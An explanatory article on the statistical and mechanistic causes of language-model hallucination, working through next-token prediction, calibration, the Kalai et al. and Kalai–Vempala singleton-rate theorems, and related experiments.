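# Why Language Models Hallucinate: Statistical and Mechanistic Causes

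## What is a hallucination, and how does a language model produce its text?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, sometimes produce statements that sound right but are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, requesting a day and month only if the model knew them. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

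The three dates contradict one another, so at least two had to be wrong. The prompt also allowed a response such as "I don't know", which researchers call an abstention. Yet each answer looked normal on its own, because it was a real date in the requested format. In a longer example from the same paper, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, a model from Meta, each gave a plausible computer science title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three titles were wrong, and the models dated the dissertation 2002, 2005 and 2007 respectively, when it dates from 2001.

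### False about the world, or unsupported by a source

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or not supported by the source the model had to work from. The definition in *HAD* (2025), a paper on training models to detect hallucinations, also covers both false and unsupported statements. The word comes from medicine, where it means perceiving something that is not there. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) points out that a language model's hallucination involves no perception. It is made-up content in reply to a question, usually with no sign that it is made up.

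One kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world, which can be caught by checking it against the facts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. A model that answers "Haruki Murakami" hallucinates, because Jon Fosse won. The prompt contains no document, so the model has to answer from its parametric knowledge, meaning the facts that training has stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

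To check whether a source supports a statement, one compares the two without considering outside facts. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article about a company whose quarterly revenue was 2.1 billion dollars, when analysts had expected 2.3 billion. A summary saying that the company beat expectations contradicts the article. Researchers who study summarisation also count a sentence that the article doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true. Many researchers call a contradiction of the source "intrinsic" and an addition that the source cannot confirm "extrinsic", but Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or reality.

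The two checks sometimes give different results. If a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply is true but contradicts the prompt. Liu and colleagues observe that a researcher who studies summarization might call this a hallucination, while one who studies question answering might not. The difference comes partly from the term's history. It first spread in machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and later came to cover false statements in general.

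Researchers still disagree about how to define hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) avoid this dispute by analysing an abstract set of errors without settling its edge cases.

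### Text as a chain of next-token probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word is often a single token, but words in other languages tend to be split more. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows that the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Splitting can affect accuracy. For example, a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, without direct access to the letters. When asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models that are poorly suited to the task, partly because of tokenization.

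Given some text so far, the context, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin use the context "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probability of a longer text then follows from the chain rule. One multiplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

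$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

After "all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the two-word continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. By multiplying token probabilities like this, a model that predicts only single tokens assigns a probability to every whole sentence, whether true or false, and to "I don't know".

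These probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The usual measure of how badly the model predicts is the cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin derive the loss at each position as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training averages this loss over the text. If the true continuation is "all the fish" and the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.25, the loss at "fish" is −log 0.25.

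| True next token | Probability from the model | Loss (minus the natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The losses add up to 2.47, an average of 0.82 per token. By the chain rule, the whole phrase has probability 0.085, whose negative logarithm is also 2.47, so lowering the total loss is the same as making the observed text more probable. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. If the probability of "fish" rose to 0.5 and the others stayed the same, the average loss would fall to 0.59.

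The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each token that occurred, and it has no term for truth. If the training text gives one birthday and the model favours another, the loss is equally high whether or not the text is correct. At every step of training, the model also receives the actual earlier tokens from the text, whatever it predicted for them, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. When the model later writes on its own, it has to rely on the earlier tokens it generated.

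### Calibration

Cross-entropy has a side effect, calibration, that much of the theory of hallucination relies on. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. The statistician Philip Dawid set out this strict definition in 1982. A looser one requires only that the average forecast match the average frequency of rain.

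We can score the forecaster with the same loss as the language model. Over many mornings that no one can tell apart, with rain on 30% of them, a forecast of 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A forecast of 10% averages 0.76, because its loss is large when it does rain, and a forecast of 50% averages 0.69. Forecasting the true frequency gives the lowest average loss. For a language model, contexts correspond to mornings and a particular next token corresponds to rain, so minimizing the loss pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the training text.

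Calibration means that a forecaster's stated uncertainty is accurate, and a forecaster can be calibrated without predicting well. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, even if they use no information about that day's weather. The uncertainty may also be very large, as it would be for the birthday of a person the training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues build a statistical theory on that case.

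How well calibrated a real model is depends on its stage of training. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining alone and less so after reinforcement learning. These results are weaker evidence about free-form text, where one fact has many wordings, because a model's probabilities are easier to read when the only possible answers are A to D. Jurafsky and Martin describe language models in general as not well calibrated.

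### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which an early GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of similar requests occur in text.

Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three steps. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict the responses in a large collection of instructions paired with good responses, still under the cross-entropy loss. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has preferred one response, and raises the probability of the preferred one. The last step is reinforcement learning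 on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the model is rewarded for correct results.

Post-training can therefore make a model abstain more or less often. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce from a public preference dataset, the question is "What is malaria?" The preferred response describes the disease, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible because malaria is well documented. In a second pair, on whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred response falsely states that Americans call every processed, bottled food a smoothie. According to the textbook, such data still helps as long as the preferred response is better than the rejected one. Because these two pairs were chosen for a textbook, they cannot show how common either pattern is.

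### Drawing a token at a time

When a user types a question, the software combines it with any earlier conversation and a standing set of instructions called the system prompt. The software splits this text into tokens, the network returns a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. It appends that token to the context and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a special token that ends the response.

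A model can pick the next token in two basic ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the textbook example "all" would be drawn 44% of the time and "that" 8%. Chatbots normally sample, with settings such as temperature that sharpen or flatten the probabilities first. The three different birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 suggest sampling, since greedy decoding on an identical prompt would have repeated one date.

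When a model samples its text, a single draw can decide whether the answer is true. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers "KRASG12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRASG12D", which differs in the last letter and is wrong.

### Inside the network

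Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard architecture for language models. The model first represents each token in the context as an embedding, a list of typically many hundreds of numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers.

The engineering college Rose-Hulman (2025) teaches its students to picture this as a set of streams. Every position in the text has its own running internal state, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it without replacing what was there. A layer consists of attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one token reads the streams of earlier tokens and copies some of what it finds into that token's stream. Some heads have recognisable jobs, such as linking a pronoun to an earlier mention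 of the same person. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, computing on that position's state and adding the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the network turns the state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. (Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 yield the 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 of the textbook example.) Since the next token depends on this state, all the information needed for the answer has to reach it. Given the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", the network has to combine the words of the title, carry the result to the end of the question, and produce the name "Charles Darwin", which is not in the prompt. Researchers call this retrieval of a fact stored in the weights recall.

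### Where a cause can act

Cossio sorts the causes of hallucination into those that lie in the data, the model and the prompt. Following the text from training to answer divides the model's share more finely. For a wrong birthday, the cause could lie at any of these stages, or at several of them together:

- Training data. The text may lack the date, contain it only once, or contain a wrong one.
- Training objective. Cross-entropy fits the model to the way text usually continues, and a question about a birthday usually continues with a date.
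- Post-training. The examples, preferences and rewards may favour any answer over an abstention.
- Generation. A random draw may land on an improbable date, and every later token then follows from it.
- Internal recall. The weights may hold the right date and the network may still fail to bring it out, or the weights may hold no date and the network may produce one regardless.

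## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

A base model would make false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. But not all models err. Kalai and colleagues mention one that always outputs "I don't know" and one that picks a document from an error-free training text and reproduces it. So if cross-entropy training causes hallucination, it must push models away from both.

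### Why the loss favours guessing

Lowering the cross-entropy loss makes the training text more probable under the model, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, a text with probability zero has an infinite loss. The model that always abstains therefore has an infinite loss on every sentence except its abstention. The copying model has the lowest possible loss on its training text, but an infinite loss on any true sentence outside it. The goal of pretraining is to match the whole distribution that the training text came from, so a good model has to give some probability to sentences it has never seen.

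Suppose a new sentence gives the birthday of someone who does not appear in the training text. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.90, whatever the date is. If it puts 90% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the loss is 8.20. If it puts 90% on one guessed date and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the loss averages 8.18. The even spread has the lowest loss, but a model that samples from it will pick a wrong date 364 times out of 365. Loss is lowest when the probability of "I don't know" matches how often it appears in the text, and it rarely appears in text about birthdays.

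### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a general theorem, published as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They show that any model that generates text can also be used to test which texts are valid. If that test works badly, the model must generate errors.

The analysis divides plausible texts, which exclude gibberish, into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training distribution $p$ assigns zero probability to every error. The pretrained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, over the same texts. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the texts in $E$.

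The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* next defines a classification task called "Is it valid?", in which a classifier labels texts as valid or as errors. Half of the texts are valid ones drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. This task is easier than pretraining because the classifier can learn from labelled errors, while a base model sees only unlabelled text.

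To use a language model as the classifier, one takes the probability the model gives to a text and accepts the text as valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of examples that this rule gets wrong. For any model, the theorem gives

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

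The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts that the rule accepts. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to those texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

### The proof

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are accepting errors. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the classification examples, because errors are half of the examples and all equally likely. The model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. So above the threshold, the generation error rate is at least twice the classification error rate.

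Below the threshold, the classifier's only mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Let $B$ be the set of all rejected texts. Since $p$ puts probability only on valid texts, and valid texts are half of the examples, these mistakes add $p(B)/2$ to the classification error, or $p(B)$ to twice that error. The model gives $B$ a total probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this is on valid texts, because $B$ contains at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$, is on errors. Adding the bounds for texts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

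Nothing in the proof depends on transformers or on producing text one token at a time.

### Why training pushes δ towards zero

A small $\delta$ is a much weaker condition than Dawid's calibration, because the model and the training data only have to match in the total probability above a single threshold. Even a model without any knowledge can meet it by giving every plausible text the same probability, since no text then passes the threshold and $\delta$ is zero. One can estimate $\delta$ by sampling texts from the training data and from the model and comparing the shares above the threshold.

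Kalai and colleagues use a rescaling argument to explain why cross-entropy training should make $\delta$ small. If we multiply the model's probability for every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the loss changes by $\ln(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)) - p(T)\ln s$. The slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, whose size is $\delta$. For example, if the model gives the texts in $T$ a total probability of 0.7 but their share in the training distribution is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, both the slope and $\delta$ are zero at a minimum of the loss.

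The GPT-4 calibration measurements support this only indirectly, since they do not cover $\delta$ itself. Experiments that deliberately break calibration provide further evidence. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Miao and Kearns cut hallucinations by up to 40% by giving selected training examples extra weight, which concentrated probability on facts in the data. But miscalibration does not always help. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training example, also disturbs calibration, but it can move probability onto unseen text. The same paper links it to more hallucinations.

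### Checking the bound on models that never err

The theorem must also hold for models that never err. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check it for a perfect model, a model that always abstains and a model that outputs random valid statements. A similar check with round numbers shows the effect of $\delta$. Suppose abstentions make up 10% of the training distribution, 20% of its probability lies on true statements missing from the training sample, and $|V|/|E|$ is small enough to ignore.

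| Model | $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies its training sample | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches the distribution exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on seen text, spreads 20% evenly over the unseen | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about 0.2 |

The copying model and the spreading model are equally bad classifiers, because both reject the true statements that the sample missed. The copying model avoids errors by giving the sampled text more probability than that text has in the wider distribution. Cross-entropy penalises this excess, and removing it moves probability onto unseen text, most of which is false. A model that matched the distribution exactly would avoid this problem, but it would need far more training text than anyone could collect.

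### An unseen birthday

The bound is nearly exact for an unseen birthday. One date is true and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364. A model that has learned nothing about the person gives each date probability 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the examples, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0.

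If "I don't know" also counts as valid, there are two valid responses, and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 0.995. The actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

Adding abstentions to the training text reduces errors only in proportion to how often the text abstains. If the text abstains on 40% of such questions, a calibrated model also abstains 40% of the time and guesses otherwise, which gives an error rate of about 60%. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues construct a learner that is perfectly calibrated but still hallucinates. It memorises the answers it has seen, abstains on unseen questions as often as the training text does, and guesses evenly the rest of the time. They also derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

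Spelling is different because it follows rules that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences, so the classifier makes few mistakes and the bound is low. Kalai and colleagues compare the two cases to labelling photographs of pets. With millions of examples, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples would let it work out a pet's birthday from its photo.

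### Errors from poor models

A classifier can also fail when a pattern exists but the model cannot represent it. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", respectively. Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability, $q$, after each. It is wrong with probability $1 - q$ after "She" and $q$ after "He", so its average error rate is 1/2 whatever $q$ is, and more training text can't change this.

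They derive the same figure from a theorem about questions with exactly one correct answer among $C$ choices and no option to abstain:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest "Is it valid?" error that any model of a given type can reach at any threshold. For trigram models on this pair of prompts, $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is 1/2 and $C$ is 2. The formula contains no $\delta$, so miscalibration cannot reduce these errors.

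Letter counting is a more recent example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues infer that R1 is the better model for this task, assuming the two had similar training data. The forum post *Paper close reading* makes a closer comparison, but with only a few trials. DeepSeek's chatbot answered 3 with its reasoning mode off and 1 with it on. When asked for Kalai's birthday, however, it made up dates in both modes unless the prompt explicitly allowed it to say it didn't know. This fits the theory, since reasoning can make up for a poor representation of letters but cannot supply a missing date.

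Fabricated book and article references may also belong here. People usually mention a publication many times, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Limited memory can cause errors even when the training text contains every fact. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a model that only has to recognise the facts it has seen and treat everything else as false. They compare it to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set and occasionally accepts one that does not. If facts are rare among plausible claims, a filter that recognises every fact but wrongly accepts 1% of other claims needs about 6.6 bits per fact. Wrongly accepting only 0.1% takes about 10 bits. With too little memory, a model minimises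 cross-entropy by recognising every fact and giving some false claims the same confidence as the facts. Guo and Li found this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings, and in pretrained models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs.

### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume a finite set of plausible texts, which is only a minor restriction because real models only handle texts up to a maximum length. They also assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and they expect these to raise models' error rates, though they do not prove it.

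To cover questions and answers, they assume that the training text consists of ideal dialogues, with the same mix of questions that users later ask. Most pretraining text is very different, and they expect the mismatch to cause more errors, again without a proof. Here, the term $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A single yes-or-no question in the mix makes this term at least 1, because it has only one wrong answer, and the bound then no longer guarantees any errors. Questions with many correct wordings also weaken the bound, so it works best for short answers in a fixed format, such as dates.

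The theorem also treats every response as either valid or an error, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

### Objections

Haupt (2025), in slides for a Stanford talk titled *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a good case that $\delta$ and $|V|/|E|$ are small, but was less sure that the classification task is hard. The proof in the *Nature* supplement shows that it is hard for arbitrary facts. Training carries no information about the true answer to an unseen question, so one can treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training, and no classifier can beat chance on average. For facts that partly follow a pattern, such as a birthplace that can be partly guessed from a surname, the theorem does not determine how large $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is.

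*Paper close reading* questions whether the reduction is trivial, because any generator becomes a classifier once one sets a threshold. Kalai and colleagues do use that construction, in a short proof, but their theorem also gives a precise relation between the generator's and classifier's error rates and shows when it guarantees nothing. The post also doubts that purely random facts explain most hallucinations, and points to reasoning mistakes such as a wrong sign in the solution of a quadratic equation. The theorem can count such a mistake as an error, but it does not explain why the model made it. The post is based only on the paper's introduction and allows that the rest might answer these doubts.

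Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala to ask whether a model could avoid hallucination just by being miscalibrated. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, and they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing new statements, as the copying model does. More training data alone does not prevent hallucination while the model keeps innovating.

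The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but it fails for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it has never seen.

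## How do facts seen only once set a minimum error rate?

A base model guesses at facts that its training text never mentioned, so its error rate depends on how often such facts come up. Nobody can count them directly because they are not in the text, but statisticians can estimate how often they come up by using the facts that the text mentions exactly once.

### Estimating what the data lack

Suppose a birdwatcher notes 20 birds: eight robins, five blackbirds, four wrens, one heron, one kingfisher and one owl. The probability that the next bird will belong to a species not yet seen is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of sightings, which here gives 3/20, or 15%. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

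To see why it works, cross one sighting off the list and check whether it would have been new to the other 19. It would for the heron, the kingfisher and the owl, but for none of the other 17. So 15% of the sightings were new compared with all the rest, and the next bird is in almost the same position. If species $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected share of species seen once among $N$ sightings is

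$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

which is exactly the expected missing mass after $N-1$ sightings. The estimate works however common or rare the species are, provided the sightings are independent, and its error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 million samples, a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their *Nature* supplement puts it within 0.0006 of the true missing mass with 99% probability.

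For a language model, mentions of facts replace sightings, and the estimate is the singleton rate, the share of all mentions that are of facts mentioned only once. If ten sentences give birthdays, and six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and two each give a different stranger's, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the four distinct birthdays appear only once.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

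Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum hallucination rate from this estimate. They consider arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. By contrast, anyone who understands numbers can check an inequality they have never seen. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one claim, that every claim in the training data is true, and that false claims vastly outnumber true ones.

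The key assumption, called regularity, is that given the training data, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing later. Claims about real lunches don't quite satisfy this, because a person who ate soup at one café on Tuesday did not also eat a sandwich at another. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker version of the theorem that allows such dependence but has a larger correction. Someone who eats the same lunch every day violates the assumption more seriously, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly.

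The lower bound also requires a different definition of calibration. A trigram model is calibrated token by token, yet most of what it writes is gibberish, and one fact can have a huge number of wordings. The new definition therefore applies to claims, and a claim's probability is the total probability of all the texts that express it. A model is calibrated if, for every probability value, the claims to which it gives that value have the same total probability under the model as in the training distribution.

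A calibrated model can still put most of a group's probability on false claims. Suppose it gives each of a million unseen lunch claims a probability of one in ten million, for a total of 10%. Those claims also make up 10% of what people write, so the model matches the group's total. But only 1,000 of the claims are true, so 9.99 of the model's 10 percentage points go to false ones. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from matching such totals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

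For any training algorithm, the theorem then gives, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of true claims, $|H|$ the number of false ones and $n$ the number of training documents. If false claims outnumber true ones a million to one and there are 100 million documents, the last two terms together come to 0.001.

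A calibrated model has to give unseen claims roughly as much probability as they have in the training distribution. This probability is the missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate. When the facts are regular, the model has no basis for favouring the true claims among the unseen ones, and true claims are so rare that nearly all the probability lands on false ones. If a group mixes seen and unseen claims, some probability could shift back to the seen ones, but Kalai and Vempala show that this effect is small for regular facts.

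They also show that nobody can prove a much higher minimum, because a simple algorithm can be almost perfectly calibrated and never hallucinate more often than the singleton rate. It memorises the training facts and spreads a total probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen claims.

Kalai and Vempala did not measure the singleton rate of real text. They give a hypothetical example in which half of all lunch posts appear only once, so about half of a calibrated model's lunch claims would be false. They argue that items can appear only once even in a corpus covering much of the web, because developers work hard to remove duplicates and because, in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the dataset grows.

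### Adding questions and abstentions

In this theorem the model writes without a prompt and cannot answer "I don't know". The version that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025 and 2026 adds prompts and abstentions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a fixed set of possible answers. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or an abstention such as "I don't know". A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by all $N$ examples, including those with abstentions.

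If the smallest number of wrong answers to any question is $|E|$, then with probability at least 99%

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

This follows from the "Is it valid?" theorem. On questions that the training text never answers, a classifier can do no better than chance, so twice its error rate roughly equals the missing mass. The singleton rate estimates that mass. The calibration gap $\delta$ is the same as in the theorem, and keeping it small is easier than meeting Kalai and Vempala's requirement of calibration across all groups of claims.

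Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday examples, a fifth of them singletons, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. The second term is 2/364, or 0.005, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.015. Subtracting both from the singleton rate of 0.2 gives a minimum error rate of 0.18 − δ, if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text does. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is 76.4/31.6, or 2.4, so the bound is negative and rules out no error rate.

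Kalai and colleagues' calibrated learner memorises the answers it has seen. Its error rate is, again with 99% probability, at most sr − sr/(L + 1) + 13/√N, where L is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For a singleton rate of 20%, the two formulas give these limits.

| Training examples | Correction term | Minimum error rate if δ = 0 | Maximum for the calibrated learner |
|---|---|---|---|
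| 1,000 | 2.42 | none | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |

The minimum error rate rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. With fewer examples, the formula is too loose to guarantee errors, but this doesn't mean that models trained on little data are more accurate.

The calibrated learner answers all 20 million singletons correctly. Its errors come from people whose birthdays it never saw. The singletons matter because we can infer from their number how many such people there are.

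### Tests with controlled training data

Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns ran the first experiments on this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which *PNAS* published in February 2026. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Every training example was a film record with six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by repeating some records more than others, then trained each model on 10,000 examples and had it generate 10,000 records.

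As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows this slower rise because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the exact formula because the strength of each effect varied greatly between models and datasets. Bigram models also choose a year based only on the genre, so they can splice two true records into a false one, and the experiment does not separate these errors from those caused by missing facts.

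They then kept the singleton rate fixed and changed the calibration. Counting 312 of the 5,000 examples twice halved hallucination in some cases. Counting all 5,000 twice had no effect, because every proportion stayed the same.

In a second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. In one run with Google's T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training, and hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed level, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. They attribute the drop in hallucination to the model assigning more probability to the repeated facts, which leaves less for uncertain claims.

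In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples early in training cut hallucinations by only 8 to 10%, compared with the 40% above. Repeating them late made hallucination worse.

These experiments support the direction of both effects, with hallucination increasing as singletons increase and decreasing with the right kind of miscalibration. However, they used only thousands of examples, and the transformers were already pretrained before they saw the biographies. Nobody has yet varied the singleton rate across a full pretraining run on web text, where facts overlap and one document contains many of them.

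### Probability outside the training data

A miscalibrated model can have a lower error rate, but it will very probably still hallucinate as long as it gives probability to unseen statements. Das and Srivastava derive this from the same regularity assumption. If the model spreads that probability widely, most of it falls on false statements because there are so many of them. If the model concentrates it on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false, because nothing in the data singles out the true ones.

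With at most a million facts among a trillion unseen statements, their bound implies with 99% probability that the model assigns at least 99.99% of its probability outside the training data to false statements. The bound also has no term for the size of the training set. Kalai and Vempala's bound, which rests on weaker assumptions, becomes uninformative as the data grow, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination.

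Das and Srivastava repeated the film experiment and found that the hallucination rate exactly matched the rate of unseen statements. In another test, they trained models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text was a review. The share of failures closely followed the share of unseen texts. This is weaker evidence about hallucination, because a text may fail the test by being incoherent, whereas a hallucination is plausible.

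Regularity is also the assumption most open to challenge. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that it implies a model could discover almost nothing true. But in science, some unseen claims are more plausible than others. They trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and scored the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. Models whose training data had more singletons made more correct discoveries.

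In this analysis, a model that proposes new claims with even odds of being true can expect to make one discovery, a new claim that is true, for each hallucination. So the singleton rate indicates how often a calibrated model makes claims that are not in its training data. The share of those claims that are false depends on the patterns in the subject, and almost all of them are false for strangers' birthdays.

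### The puzzle of invented references

The theorem sets almost no minimum error rate for references to publications, yet models often invent them. Like birthdays, titles follow no rule that lets a reader deduce them, and far more plausible titles exist than real ones. But authors and publishers want people to find their work. Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Hardly any paper would therefore be a singleton, except perhaps one published in the last day or so.

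Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause is limited capacity, since a model's weights have to store titles along with everything else. They note that, if so, a model could benefit from consulting a database of facts as it writes, even one built only from its training data.

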